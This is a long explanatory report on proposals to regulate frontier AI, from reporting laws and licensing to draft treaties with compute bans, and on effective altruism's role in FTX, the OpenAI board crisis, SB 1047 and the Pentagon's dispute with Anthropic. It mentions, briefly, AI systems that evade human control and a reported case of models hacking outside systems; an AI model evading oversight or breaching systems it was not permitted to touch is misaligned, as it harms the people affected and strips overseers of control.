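Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give more detail in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be very hard to find.

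Computing power is only a proxy for danger. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### From reporting to prohibition

The mildest rules require companies to report what they are doing. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, used the same threshold but applied only to models that cost over $100 million, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that newer state laws are converging on requiring developers to write and publish safety plans.

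California's current law, SB 53, also starts at 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and it aims to prevent catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* explains the European Union AI Act's special rules for the most powerful models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

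Licensing goes further, because a company has to get permission before it acts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers requiring a licence to release the most capable models widely, and possibly to develop them. It compares this to the rules for airlines, power stations, medicines and banks. The stated reason is public safety, including protection from biological weapons, cyberattacks and systems that evade human control.

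The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) offered Congress a complete licensing bill. In the Center's *Release*, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said he wanted people to enjoy AI's benefits "without undermining humanity's future". He also argued that private companies lack the incentives to deal with the risk themselves. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the bill section by section. Models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations would face no restrictions. Developers of larger models would have to register their plans and test the models every month. If a model showed dangerous abilities or approached the frontier of AI development, its developer would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the finished model and its release.

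Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined rules that would, unlike the Center's bill, limit how fast the whole industry improves its models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists the main elements:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block its training or release.
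- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The law limits the rate at which AI advances across the industry.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. Amodei's reasons for pacing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), include loss of control, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he rejects a pause. Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After seeing the 14-day promise, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the reduced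 speed from 50 to 85.

Yudkowsky made a much stricter proposal in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down all large groups of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the compute that anyone could use for training, with no exception for armies. The cap would fall as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large data centre, others should be willing to destroy it from the air. *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, states that he called on the United States to bomb data centres and "threaten nuclear war". The claim about bombing is accurate. On nuclear weapons, he wrote that governments should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs, which is alarming but not a call to threaten nuclear war.

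Others have tried to turn such demands into treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban AI development above one level of compute and require states to regulate it above a lower one. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would also require developers to report runs above 10²² operations in advance, and place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under international monitoring. In the preamble, they justify the treaty as a way to prevent "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". People could keep using existing models but do only limited further training on them.

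Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose almost the same limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and would put the United States and China in charge. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

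| Law or proposal | Compute threshold (operations) | Enforcer | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | 10²⁶ | State attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | State attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| European Union, in force | 10²⁵ | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
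| Anderljung and colleagues | "Some very large amount" | A licensing authority | Fines, loss of licence |
| Center for AI Policy | 10²⁴ for monitoring, with permits for riskier models | A new federal agency | Up to 25 years in prison for knowing defiance |
| Amodei | Frontier models | Government agencies and licensed testers | A block on training or release |
| Yudkowsky (2023) | A falling cap, with no figure | Governments acting together | Air strikes as a last resort |
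| Yudkowsky and Soares | Report at 10²², ban at 10²⁴ | A new international agency and its member states | National penalties, trade sanctions, force as a last resort |
| Scher and colleagues | Approval at 10²², ban at 10²⁴ | A coalition led by the United States and China | Economic sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports the European penalties, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports the New York fine.

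### How many chips a threshold allows

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an H100 can perform about 990 trillion useful operations per second during training, or 9.9 × 10¹⁴. The time needed to reach a threshold is therefore:

threshold ÷ (number of chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) seconds

For 16 chips and a threshold of 10²⁴, this comes to 63 million seconds, or two years.

| Threshold | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
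|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (reporting in the draft treaties) | 7 days | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10²⁴ (ban in the draft treaties) | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ (European Union) | 20 years | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ (California and New York) | 200 years | 3 years | 12 days |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals. But Nvidia's newer B200 has about as much computing power as 2.3 H100s, so a standard server with eight B200s would already exceed the limit.

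If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, the chips for a run of 10²⁴ operations cost about $560,000, which a university or a small company might spend. The chips for a run of 10²⁶ cost $56 million, which only a well-funded developer could spend. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the strict threshold, 10²⁴, when companies were already exceeding it. They count between 50 and 100 models that had done so by mid-2025.

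### Does AI safety require totalitarianism?

Brian Chau argues in From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* that effective altruists themselves have admitted the claim in his title. His evidence is Anderljung and colleagues' paper on frontier regulation, which he describes as written "by EAs, for EAs".

That description fits only some of its 24 authors. Markus Anderljung, the first listed, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Holden Karnofsky commented on a draft. But the authors also included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, an economist at the Brookings Institution and two lawyers from a commercial firm. The paper says that being listed as an author does not mean agreeing with every claim.

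Anderljung and colleagues say that licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", and only if milder rules appear inadequate. They thought licensing could be an excessive burden on the models of 2023, and they warned against overregulation. Chau ends with a demand for "totalitarian crackdowns" in quotation marks, but he wrote those words himself as parody, and nobody in the paper calls for totalitarianism.

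Chau's more interesting argument is that the three problems the paper identifies are synonyms for freedom. The paper says that models develop unexpected abilities, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. To Chau, this means that people can innovate, build on each other's work and share software. In 2023, for example, Meta gave selected researchers a language model called LLaMA, and within a week people had posted it publicly. Chau would call this free exchange, but it also left Meta unable to take the model back. Whether the free exchange or the loss of control matters more depends on how dangerous the model is.

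Chau says that the paper's examples of harm are all hypothetical. This is largely true of harm to the public, but the paper cites a real experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules and found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. His objection to the discretion regulators would have is stronger. The proposed rules cover models that "could" have dangerous abilities, even if nobody has shown that they do, and a hostile regulator could apply such a test to almost any new model.

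He was much less hostile to limits on hardware. In From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, his response to the 2024 paper on computing power, he accepted that these limits are by far the easiest to reconcile with individual rights. He called a neutral compute cap the best theoretical "middle ground" between effective altruists and people who want faster AI, because one number would apply to every company and leave officials less room for favouritism. But he doubted that politicians would stop at a cap, and he feared that a government with a registry of chips would soon want to control the chips' owners.

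### The powers in the American bills

Reason's criticism of the bill from the Center for AI Policy is closer to the bill's actual text. According to the magazine, the head of the new agency could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months without anyone else's approval. After the president declared an emergency, officials could seize and destroy equipment. Buying or giving away a single listed chip without the right form would be a crime.

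Mowshowitz, who supports much of the bill, confirms that its emergency powers are broad. They include seizing models and stopping all frontier development, and the president could keep them for a year before needing Congress's agreement. He asks what else a president should do about an AI system that poses an immediate threat. That is a good argument for a power to stop one dangerous project, but a weaker one for a power to stop all frontier development.

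The bill also contains safeguards that Reason leaves out or plays down:

- The Senate would have to confirm the agency's head, and senior staff could not own AI shares.
- Panels of three judges, chosen at random, would decide on permits, normally within 60 days.
- A company could appeal to a board and then to the ordinary courts.
- The longest prison terms would apply only to people who knowingly broke the rules.

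Reason complains that the agency would govern even weather forecasting, but a forecaster could use a fast-track form less than two pages long. However, appeals would do little for a company if officials had already destroyed its equipment. Mowshowitz also found parts of the bill that support the magazine's criticism. Officials could consider an applicant's reputation, which might let them refuse a company they disliked. The yearly review would cover whether safety thresholds were strict enough, but not whether they had become unnecessarily strict.

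Reason magazine is less convincing about SB 1047. It claims that developers would have to prove their models could "never" cause critical damage, and then complains that the bill uses variations of "reasonable" more than 30 times. A duty to take reasonable precautions requires much less than proof that harm is impossible. The magazine also says that a new state agency would set the compute threshold, but Morgan Lewis shows that by August 2024 the bill itself fixed the figure until 2027. Legislators had also removed the new agency by then.

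Amodei's plan would let the government block training inside a company, which is a greater power than blocking a product. He wants officials to follow a "well-defined administrative process" so that they cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. How much this protects a company depends on whether an independent court can overrule the officials.

### Inspectors, researchers and air strikes

The draft treaties support the charge of authoritarianism better than the paper Chau chose. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban research that makes AI more capable or more efficient, including new training methods and better chips. The international agency could interview researchers who had worked on these subjects and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. Each country would set its own penalties. In their notes, Yudkowsky and Soares mention that if penalties need to be severe, one possible model is a 1946 American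 law that allowed the death penalty for betraying atomic secrets.

The agency's head could tighten the limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of a 15-member council approved it. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Member states could attack data centres as a last resort, even in countries that had never signed. They would have to publish their reasons, avoid harming civilians where practical and stop once the danger was over, and they could not annex territory. They would still decide for themselves when an attack was necessary, because the council would review an attack but would not have to approve it first.

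These powers over one industry and its workers are exceptional, but they are far narrower than the universal surveillance in Bostrom's paper on vulnerable worlds. A person who does no AI research and owns no large group of chips would have little contact with the inspectors. The agency would not be a singleton, since it would have no army and would depend on its member states for money and enforcement.

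Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system for monitoring chips and researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries, though they do not explain how these would restrain a government that already ignores its own laws. They mainly reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

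This reply fits awkwardly with the rest of their case. They think developers are not on track to make a superintelligence safe, so they mainly expect that nobody will control it, rather than that a few people will. The comparison is more persuasive for weaker AI systems, which a government could use for surveillance and propaganda without any breakthrough in safety. But their treaty would allow such systems to stay in use.

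### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Two well-known critics object that licensing would concentrate power even if officials behaved well. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, had commented on a draft of Anderljung and colleagues' paper. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that strict licensing would give only a few companies and governments full access to the best models, leaving everyone else with whatever restricted versions they offered. He preferred regulating harmful uses of AI and keeping its development open, so that more people could study the dangers and build defences.

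The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He used an old comparison with Prohibition in the United States, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they profited from it. In his view, sincere people who fear AI are the Baptists, and executives who want protection from new competitors are the bootleggers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had a financial interest too.

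The Center for AI Policy's bill gives this argument some support. Officials would consider an applicant's resources and past record, which favours established companies. A developer would also need several permits for each model. The bill offers help to small businesses and lower fees for open-source projects. But Mowshowitz, who favours strict rules, concludes that dangerous models released for anyone to download could hardly qualify for a permit, because their developers could not trace users, stop them from changing the models or shut the models down. Howard's fear about open development is therefore well founded for models in the riskier category.

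The laws in California and New York are much less open to this objection, because their main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. A start-up would gain a small advantage from being exempt.

The evidence is mixed on whether Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company. But a compulsory wait would delay the company with the best model, and Anthropic is one of the leading companies.

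A complete ban on larger models would affect competition differently. OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer build better models, which would destroy much of the value investors expect from them. But they could keep selling their existing models, and no newcomer could lawfully train one with as much compute. Unless governments also controlled prices or made companies share their models, the treaty might protect the leading firms from competition for decades. The main exception would be models that other companies had already released for anyone to use.

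### Do falling training costs force tighter limits?

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, less than one after three years, and a fifth of one after four years to keep the same abilities out of reach. A fifth of an H100 is roughly the power of an expensive gaming card. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

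This is why they want to restrict research as well as chips. If nobody finds better algorithms, the limit can stay where it is. This would avoid searches of people's homes, but controlling what scientists may study and publish is also a serious loss of freedom. A research ban might also fail suddenly. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

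Compute limits have to keep tightening only if they aim to stop anyone, anywhere, from ever reaching a certain level of ability. California's rules are meant to show what the largest developers are doing, and those developers will probably keep using more than 10²⁶ operations even as their methods improve. In five years a company might match one of today's 10²⁶-operation models with only 4 × 10²³ operations and escape the rules, but that would matter less if the model were by then well behind the frontier and its dangers were familiar.

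A treaty might also have to control how people use existing models. When Yudkowsky and Soares published their draft in 2025, they thought AI systems could not yet contribute much to building superintelligence. In November 2026, Amodei proposed requiring companies to wait before using new models for this kind of research. Scher and colleagues warn that policing the use of models as well as their training would require more invasive controls.

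### How utilitarian are the strictest proposals?

These proposals have ties to effective altruism. One of the 2023 treaty's co-authors presented *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* on the movement's forum and invited readers to help develop it. *Reason* calls MIRI one of the movement's most influential organisations, although MIRI predates the movement and Yudkowsky founded it for his own reasons.

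Utilitarianism is much harder to find in the texts. *Reason* attributes the bills to longtermists' belief that extinction is infinitely bad, but the Center for AI Policy's public arguments are about catastrophic risk and companies' poor incentives. In the *Time* essay, Yudkowsky wrote about parents who feared that their young daughter would not live to grow up, and did not estimate how many people might be born in future galaxies. In a 2008 blog post, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he had warned that people who seize power for the common good are often deceiving themselves. *Reason*'s theory fits SB 1047 even less well, since one of the bill's sponsors was the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, wants to keep utilitarians away from AI.

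People with no apparent interest in utilitarianism have proposed similar powers. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill summarised by AGORA (2024), would have created a federal office to review AI models and prohibited companies from releasing risky ones. The bill's text, published by GovInfo, justifies this by citing warnings from the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies about biological, chemical and other weapons.

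Advocates do not always publish all their reasons, since a longtermist who wants votes has good cause to talk about children alive today. But the case for a treaty can be made without longtermism if the risk is high enough. Scher and colleagues think that a halt might have to last for decades. For someone who counts only people alive now, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth a delay of about sixteen months, assuming that AI would end all deaths if it did not cause extinction. On that assumption, a 30-year halt that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile if the risk was above 22.5 per cent.

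On these assumptions, the 10 per cent risk that Scher and colleagues use in their argument would justify a halt of only about 13 years. To defend a longer halt at that risk, they would have to count future generations or doubt that AI would save so many lives. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. If the risk is 50 per cent, the same calculation justifies a halt of 67 years without counting future generations.

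## Case studies of the movement's influence, 2022 to 2026

Four episodes give some evidence of how people from the movement have used money and authority, and of how others reacted: the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, the veto of a Californian bill, and the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism.

### FTX

Torres writes that effective altruism "produced" Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. This is fair as an account of his career. As a student in 2012, Bankman-Fried had lunch with MacAskill, who was urging talented people to earn as much as they could and give most of it away. He became a trader, founded the trading firm Alameda Research and then FTX, and by early 2022 had a paper fortune of more than $20 billion, which he promised to donate.

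Sam Bankman-Fried thought that donors should take much bigger risks than other people. A second million dollars does less for its owner than the first, so someone spending on himself has good reason to avoid gambling. Bankman-Fried argued that this hardly applied to a donor, because the world's needs were so large that later millions would do almost as much good as early ones. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he was willing to play, and to keep playing double or nothing.

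| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 1 in 420 trillion | 2.69 |

The expected value rises with every round while the chance of survival falls towards zero. Greaves and MacAskill consider this kind of fanaticism one of the most likely flaws in their own argument. Karnofsky rejected it in 2012, and Bankman-Fried was unusual in accepting it.

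In November 2022 customers tried to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay, because it had secretly let Alameda use their deposits. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) puts the sum at close to $8 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

When FTX collapsed, AI-safety researchers lost what had looked likely to become one of their largest sources of money. The FTX Future Fund, which Nick Beckstead ran, had hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022, and by September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other longtermist causes. The fund's staff resigned during the collapse and warned that it would probably fail to honour many of its grants. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, later returned about $27 million to the bankrupt company.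 FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, far more than it gave to AI-safety research, and the bankruptcy administrators sold those shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, gave the most damaging evidence against the theory. She testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit that framework. She had a reason to help the prosecution because she hoped for a lighter sentence, but her account is consistent with what he had told Cowen.

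Other evidence suggests that the fault lay with Bankman-Fried himself rather than with effective altruism. Days after the collapse he agreed, in messages to a Vox journalist, that his talk about ethics had largely been a front. The missing deposits were about fifty times as large as the Future Fund's commitments, and Alameda had spent heavily on repaying its lenders, buying property and backing start-ups. Two other cryptocurrency businesses, Celsius and Terraform, also collapsed in 2022. Their founders later pleaded guilty to fraud, and neither had any known connection with effective altruism.

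The fraud was also a bad bet by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian has to count the customers' losses as fully as anyone's gains, and also count the harm to every cause that depended on FTX's money and reputation. This is why the textbook by Chappell and his colleagues advises following ordinary rules. But that advice protects other people only if the person tempted to break a rule trusts it more than his own estimate of the consequences. Bankman-Fried, who was willing to stake the Earth on a 51 per cent chance, had great confidence in estimates. Two months before the collapse, Karnofsky had warned that a movement built on maximising good was dangerous unless its members were moderate in practice.

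Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* finds a similar appetite for risk in Karnofsky's hits-based grantmaking, which allowed for work "more than 90 percent likely to fail". But Open Philanthropy was risking money its donors had chosen to give, while FTX's customers had never agreed to have theirs risked. Karnofsky also accepted that backing unpopular ideas might create echo chambers, which is the more relevant comparison. *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier.

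According to Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, the scandal led many effective altruists to stop using the name. The movement has not settled how to treat those involved. Jacobin reports that Manifund, one of the movement's fundraising bodies, recently hired Ellison despite considerable uproar.

### The OpenAI board

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the company. The charter gave the board a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

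Two of the four directors who voted against Altman had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. The other two were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The movement's connection with the board went back to 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a reported $30 million (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Karnofsky took a board seat as part of that arrangement and left in 2021, the year Toner joined.

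The board gave almost no details at the time, and others supplied a motive. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Toner gave her own reasons in an interview the following May:

- Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, which directors learned of on Twitter.
- He had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.
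- He had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.
- After she co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI, he had tried to get her removed from the board.

These are complaints about honesty, which directors of any company might make. Sutskever, whose vote was essential, had no known ties to the movement. He told lawyers in 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo accusing him of lying and setting executives against one another. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board also concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. The firm thought Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

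A remark by Toner fits Khosla's theory better. When executives warned that the company might fall apart, she reportedly answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. A utilitarian who feared extinction might well say this, but so might any director who took the charter literally, since it ranked the company's survival below the good of humanity. The directors also approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. Their approach makes it harder to believe that they cared only about candour, although they did need a new chief executive after dismissing Altman.

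More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many were about to sell shares at a high price, and the directors had given them little reason to accept the decision to fire Altman. He returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. People with links to the movement had held formal power over the most prominent AI company in the world, and they lost it because the staff and the main investor opposed the firing.

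Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a *New York Times* report from September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report makes Toner's complaint about safety more plausible, but it covers events almost three years later and cannot show whether the board was right in 2023.

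### SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Of its three sponsors, only the political arm of the Center for AI Safety was mainly concerned with extinction. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against the use of algorithms in bail decisions, and the Economic Security Project, which promotes guaranteed incomes. The Hollywood actors' union also supported the bill.

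The opposition was just as mixed. OpenAI said that Congress, rather than individual states, should regulate the most advanced models. Researchers including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that developers would stop sharing models openly if they could be liable for what others did with them. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Google, Meta and many investors also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener accepted some of them, it said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

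Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so might give the public a false sense of security, since a smaller model could be just as dangerous in a hospital or a power grid. He then asked a group of experts, including Li, to propose something better. They recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53.

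| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
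| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation that caused harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also singles out the largest models, so Newsom's stated objection cannot fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. A better explanation is that SB 53 dropped the ban on risky releases and the penalties that grew with the size of the model. Companies could accept publishing their plans much more easily than either of those. Lobbying by the state's most valuable industry may have influenced him, but his respect for the experts' advice would have led to the same result.

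Effective altruists helped write and promote SB 1047, and the bill would probably have been different without them. But legislators who had never thought about future generations could support it for the same reasons they support safety rules for aircraft or chemical plants. The coalition behind it also included people who were mainly worried about jobs or discrimination.

### The campaign against effective altruism

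The Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name during a dispute over a military contract. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without a human decision. After Amodei refused the government's final offer, a senior Pentagon official called him "a liar" with "a God-complex", and President Trump banned the company's tools across the government, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

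Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February (Peacock, 2026, *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*). His statement, which members of the movement discussed in the forum thread *Department of War*, accused Anthropic of using "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to seize a veto over military operations. Hegseth wrote the phrase more than six months before the September attacks that Forlini places beside it, although that placement can make them look like part of the same campaign.

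Neither limit depended on utilitarian reasoning. One person in the forum thread pointed out that Anthropic had called autonomous weapons unreliable, not wrong in principle. The limit on surveillance protects a civil liberty, which is awkward for critics who expect effective altruists to favour mass surveillance. Hegseth argued that elected leaders, not a company's executives, should decide how to use lawful weapons. This was a serious argument, and it did not depend on the movement either. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with effective altruists, replied that the government could simply have ended the contract without also cutting Anthropic off from other companies that supply the military.

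The attacks resumed in September, after Amodei called for slower development and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Scribner reports that the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called fears about AI a hoax and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to Mathur, an account linked to the Pentagon added on 16 September that the United States would never be "an effective altruist country".

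#### The critics' arguments

Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, made a longer case in his Free Press article *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026). He objects that a "truly universal moral frame" gives no priority to one's own country, species or children. He also compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claimed special insight into the future and the right to force everyone else to comply.

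The comparison has some basis. The movement is small and highly educated, and a few funders can direct enormous sums. The employee in Hendrycks's thought experiment, who overrides a public vote to keep humans in charge, would act much as Lenin did in January 1918, when he dissolved an elected assembly in which his party had no majority. But the people Sankar criticises have mostly asked legislatures to pass laws. After Newsom vetoed their bill in California, they proposed a weaker one.

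William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, develops the point about loyalty in Compact. He argues that people rightly love their own children and country more than strangers, and that a philosophy that treats this as a defect cannot account for what makes a civilisation worth preserving. Many philosophers also reject strict impartiality. But AI could be dangerous whether or not they are right, and a patriot who thought it might kill every American would have strong reasons to restrict it.

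Thibeau also wants Congress to make AI funders disclose their grants and to make federal contractors reveal the instructions and values they train into their models. He would give the government a right to audit those models. Safety advocates want similar disclosure and audits, but his aim is to make sure that a model carries out lawful orders without "an engineer's veto".

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in reply to Amodei and Altman that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or a trick to influence the election. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) quote the exchange in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*. Sacks's challenge is a reasonable test of how much the companies will give up voluntarily, but a poor test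 of their motives. A sincere company that slowed down alone would lose customers to less cautious rivals, so it would ask for a rule that bound everybody, as would a company that wanted to shut out competitors.

Critics on the left attacked the warnings at the same time. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption left out data centres and AI weapons. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had adopted the movement because it justified their wealth. Sankar and Gyauch-Lewis both think the philosophy serves a few rich people, but Sankar thinks those people want to restrict AI, while Gyauch-Lewis is more concerned with the fortunes they are making.

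#### Other motives

The administration's hostility can be explained without philosophy. Trump believes that the United States is winning a race with China, and Forlini notes fears that a slowdown would hurt a stock market lifted by AI companies. The congressional elections were less than two months away. The dispute over the military contract was also unresolved. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

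Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026) found from Michael's disclosures that he also had a multimillion-dollar stake in one of Anthropic's direct competitors. His stake doesn't prove that he was insincere, just as the movement's shares in Anthropic don't prove that its warnings are insincere.

The label also fitted its targets loosely. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", but Scribner points out that Amodei has not identified as an effective altruist. Altman and Musk, who supported his call, are even less likely representatives of the movement.

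#### The White House accord

Two weeks after denouncing the warnings as a hoax, Trump signed an agreement on AI safety with six companies. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no legal force but mentions possible future laws. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

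Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The government's new AI task force had a different emphasis. One of its aims was to prevent "overregulation", according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

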